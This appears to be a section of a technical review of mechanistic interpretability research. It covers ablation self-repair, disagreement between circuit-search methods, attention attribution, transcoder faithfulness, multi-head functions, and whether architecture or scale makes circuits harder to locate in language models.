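*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that a model can also appear to repair itself after an ablation because a later component was already opposing the ablated one. Suppose a head adds 2 to a logit, and a later component always subtracts half of what the head adds. Ablating the head lowers the logit by 1 instead of 2, even though no component has started compensating for the loss. The paper therefore treats deletion as one of many possible ablation strengths and measures how the effects change as the strength varies. In the recipient-naming circuit, all seven heads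 that followed its rule were opposing components of this kind.

Such opposition seems to be common in newer models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found it in five of seven open model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma. Each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer just wrote. The outputs of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. When the researchers doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it entirely, the next layer sometimes wrote in the same direction, which looks more like genuine replacement.

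GPT-2, the field's standard test model, doesn't show this pattern, though most of the newer model families do. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer produces several candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones, but they did not test this. If they are right, a feature found at one layer may disappear before most of the model can use it.

The most direct remedy is to look for the components that matter more once the main ones are removed, as Gong and colleagues do, but this requires knowing the main components in advance. Another option is to stop the other heads from responding. Kamath and colleagues altered heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku to stop it completing "Aunt" with "Sally", and they had to alter fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the rest.

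### Two search methods find two circuits

Automated searches estimate the effect of each patch instead of running it. Li and Subramani used two such methods, EAP-IG and RelP, on models with two to four billion parameters. Both methods multiply the difference between a component's activations on two prompts by an estimate of how strongly the output depends on that component. To get this estimate, EAP-IG averages gradients over points between the two prompts, while RelP passes importance backwards through the model by a rule that preserves the total from layer to layer.

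The study measured overlap by dividing the number of components in both circuits by the number in either. For the same task, the two methods' circuits had an average overlap of 0.23. If each circuit had 24 components, they would share nine ($9/39\approx0.23$). Two random sets, each containing a tenth of the model's components, would score about 0.05, so the methods agree more than chance. But EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, or about 17 of 24 components, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

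Much of the 0.56 overlap comes from the MLP blocks that nearly every task needs. These blocks make up 93.5% and 98.5% of EAP-IG's circuits in the two Gemma 2 models. The methods' circuits overlapped less when they were made of individual neurons, at only 0.16.

A researcher who finds an induction circuit with one method and a larger circuit with another could therefore miss that the larger circuit contains the induction circuit. Using the same method for both could exaggerate the overlap. It is safer to run both methods, then use ordinary patching on the components that only one method identifies. This is practical for heads and MLP blocks, since each model has between 234 and 1,188 of them, but much harder for neurons, since each model has at least 229,000.

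### Why a head attends where it does

Attribution graphs keep attention patterns fixed, so the original graph for the "Aunt Sally" prompt showed a strong direct connection from "Sally" in the prompt to the answer "Sally", but didn't show why the model attended to that earlier token. Kamath and colleagues write that this omission makes the graphs useless for many prompts.

Their remedy, from July 2025, splits an attention score into contributions from pairs of features. The score depends on the residual stream at the position that is looking, $x_q$, and at the position it may attend to, $x_k$. If each is a sum of features $f_i$ and $g_j$ with activations $a_i$ and $b_j$, plus a remainder, the score becomes

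$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\,x_k=\sum_{i,j}a_i\,b_j\,f_i^\top W_{QK}\,g_j+\text{remaining terms}$$

Each term in the sum shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. On a prompt that mentions Aunt Mary Sue and ends with "Aunt Mary", two kinds of pair stood out. "Mary" matched "the token after Mary", which is literal induction, and "name of an aunt or uncle" matched the same concept at the earlier position. Literal and abstract matching therefore contributed largely independently to the same decision.

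The researchers also had to identify which heads carried each connection in the graph. If two features are ten layers apart in a model with 16 heads per layer, information can pass through any head or none at each layer, which gives $17^{10}$ routes, or about two trillion. To avoid this, they used sparse autoencoders to split the residual stream into features at every layer, so that each connection crosses only one layer. However, influences through the MLP layers are then no longer linear, so an explanation may apply only to the prompt under study.

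The researchers used the new graphs to explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. Some heads attend to the option marked by a "correct answer" feature and copy its letter. Suppressing that feature on the right option and adding it to a wrong one changed the model's choice. The researchers traced the feature back to others for 1945 and the end of the war, but error terms hid how information from other tokens had reached it. They could therefore follow the copying but only part of the recall it depends on, which left the connection between the two levels unclear.

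A model may check a fact without using the circuit that recalls it, which is another case against the idea that larger abilities include recall as a step. The researchers expected the model to check "The color of a banana is yellow?" by recalling the colour and comparing it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. One set of heads responded when the colour suited the fruit and another when it didn't. The same heads seemed to check sums such as "18+5=23".

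HeadVis, the tool that Luger and colleagues released in May 2026 and used to survey induction heads, also helps find the earlier heads that feed a given head. One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attends from a country to places that don't belong to it. The researchers tested it on 185 sentences of the form "… are all cities in France", each listing five cities, one of them foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

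The head's behaviour looked less sensible on ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a". An earlier head had copied Zambia features to the position of "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. This is key composition in a commercial model, between heads that are not part of an induction circuit. Finding it took several manual steps. The tool also examines only one pair of positions at a time, but all positions compete for attention, so it could miss a rule such as "attend to A if it is there, otherwise to B".

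### Stand-in models may compute differently

The transcoder used to build an attribution graph replaces the model's MLP layers, and it can reproduce their outputs through a different computation. For example, a table of sums gives the same answers as a procedure for adding, for the numbers it lists. Small error terms therefore do not show that the transcoder computes its outputs the way the MLP layers do. Luger and colleagues acknowledge that transcoder features are only assumed to be faithful to the original layer, and that this assumption sometimes fails.

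*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, compares a transcoder's features with a circuit that Hanna, Liu and Variengien described in 2023. In that circuit, MLP neurons raise the scores of years after the start year and lower the scores of earlier ones. Goodfire used GPT-2 small and the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". It trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features and reports a token accuracy of 59%, similar to earlier results.

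Many of its features were relevant, including several that become active just before larger numbers. But the most influential feature for the answer "18" promoted late years almost regardless of when the war began, so it would promote 62 even for a war that started in 1790. One feature affected the answer only when the start year was 11, and another only when it was between 6 and 14. Another promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Yet another promoted even numbers after odd ones, and was also active before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons".

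The narrow features look more like entries in a table than like the general rule in the neurons. The transcoder may still be faithful. Goodfire chose the features using a single prompt and examined each one separately, so together they might still follow the rule. But someone who saw only these features could easily describe a different mechanism from the one Hanna and colleagues found.

The best available check on a stand-in model is to intervene on the original model, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the Dallas prompt. Arora and colleagues avoid the stand-in by tracing the model's own neurons, but many neurons have several meanings, and researchers still have to interpret them.

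### One function in several heads, several functions in one

Circuit diagrams usually treat an attention head as a unit with one job. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested whether functions are spread over several heads. They trained stand-ins with 100,000 features for attention layers of an 18-layer model. The features move information between positions, and each could use a weighted mixture of the layer's attention patterns. When they restricted every feature to a single head, the stand-in usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features became harder to interpret.

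Functions may also be spread across layers. A single autoencoder for the heads in layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active features as two separate ones. Jermyn and colleagues caution that these results are preliminary, and some of them could have a simpler explanation, which is that several heads do nearly the same job. A feature restricted to one head would then miss what the others contribute, even though each head can be understood on its own.

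As of May 2026, Luger and colleagues had no confirmed example from a real language model of a function that is hard to see in any single head but clear when several heads are viewed together. The function induction heads in Gemma 2 9B come close, because most of them write only a fragment of "add one", but researchers can still describe what each fragment does.

The reverse problem, in which one head does several jobs, is easier to demonstrate. One early head in Claude 3.5 Haiku helps to measure the width of a line of text. Luger and colleagues found that it also connects the parts of long words and the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". With years, it attends strongly only for those from 1000 to 1986, a limit that the earlier analysis gave no reason to expect. Such a head could appear in the circuits for two unrelated tasks.

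Ideally, researchers would divide attention layers into units that each do one thing. Existing methods only partly succeed because each of their features can write in just one direction. General copying has to carry any token, so these methods split it into many features. Applying such a method to an induction head could break the most familiar small circuit into pieces that are harder to recognise inside a larger circuit.

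### Whether size is the problem

In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, answers multiple-choice questions. *Architecture, Not Scale* reports that standard techniques could locate a circuit in a model of that size, but that the researchers only partly understood what its components represented.

*Architecture, Not Scale*, by Venkatesh (May 2026), argues that the type of attention matters more than the number of parameters. It compares Pythia models, in which every head has its own keys and values, with Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention, where several heads share one set of keys and values and differ only in their queries. Venkatesh removed heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until performance fell by 80%. The table shows how many removals this took. The recall figures are for facts that all models in a family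 knew.

| Model | Naming the recipient | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | could not do the task | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Disabling induction took 22 removals in Pythia 1.4B but six in Qwen2.5 1.5B, which is similar in size. It also took six in Qwen2.5 7B, so a larger model can need fewer removals than a smaller one with a different design.

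However, one removal can affect more heads in Qwen than in Pythia. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, six heads share each set of keys and values, so removing one set affects all six. Six removals could therefore disable up to 36 heads, more than the 22 in Pythia. Qwen's circuit may be spread as widely as Pythia's but take fewer removals to disable.

The results for recipient naming and recall have another weakness. In the two larger Qwen models, the most important heads for both tasks are in layer 0, which processes the text first, so removing them may disrupt almost everything the model does. Venkatesh found that removing a random head from the middle layers didn't harm recipient naming, but that doesn't rule out general disruption from layer 0. Measuring how removing the layer 0 heads affects unrelated tasks and ordinary text would be a better check. The induction results are less open to this objection,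 because the Qwen heads with the strongest induction patterns are in the middle and later layers.

The figures for the smallest Qwen model are also inconsistent. The results table gives one removal for factual recall, but the text says eight. The argument that recall collapses to a single bottleneck somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters relies on the larger number, so it is uncertain. The two families also differ in their training data, tokenizers and training methods, and Venkatesh used different prompt formats for recall. Isolating the effect of attention would require training models that differ only in their attention. No model in the study has more than about seven billion parameters, so the results don't establish whether circuits remain easy to locate in much larger ones.

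Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026) report automated circuit extraction at 70 billion parameters in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*. Their program groups related features, searches the groups, and then refines the result. "Hierarchical" in the title refers to this search, not to circuits that contain other circuits. For modular arithmetic in Llama 70B, they report a circuit of 347 features that preserves 82% of the model's performance.

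The study is not reliable enough to settle whether such extraction works. It reports an exhaustive search of GPT-2 small in four hours, but searching every combination of the 6,144 features in the model's dictionary would be impossible, because the number of possible circuits doubles with each feature. The conclusion gives the similarity between circuits in different models as 52–82%, but the results include values as low as 38%. The code is available only on request.

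The method also leaves out attention heads, so it cannot find an induction circuit inside a larger one. Uddin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also acknowledge that people may be unable to understand a circuit as large as the one they report for Llama 70B, which has 8,923 connections.
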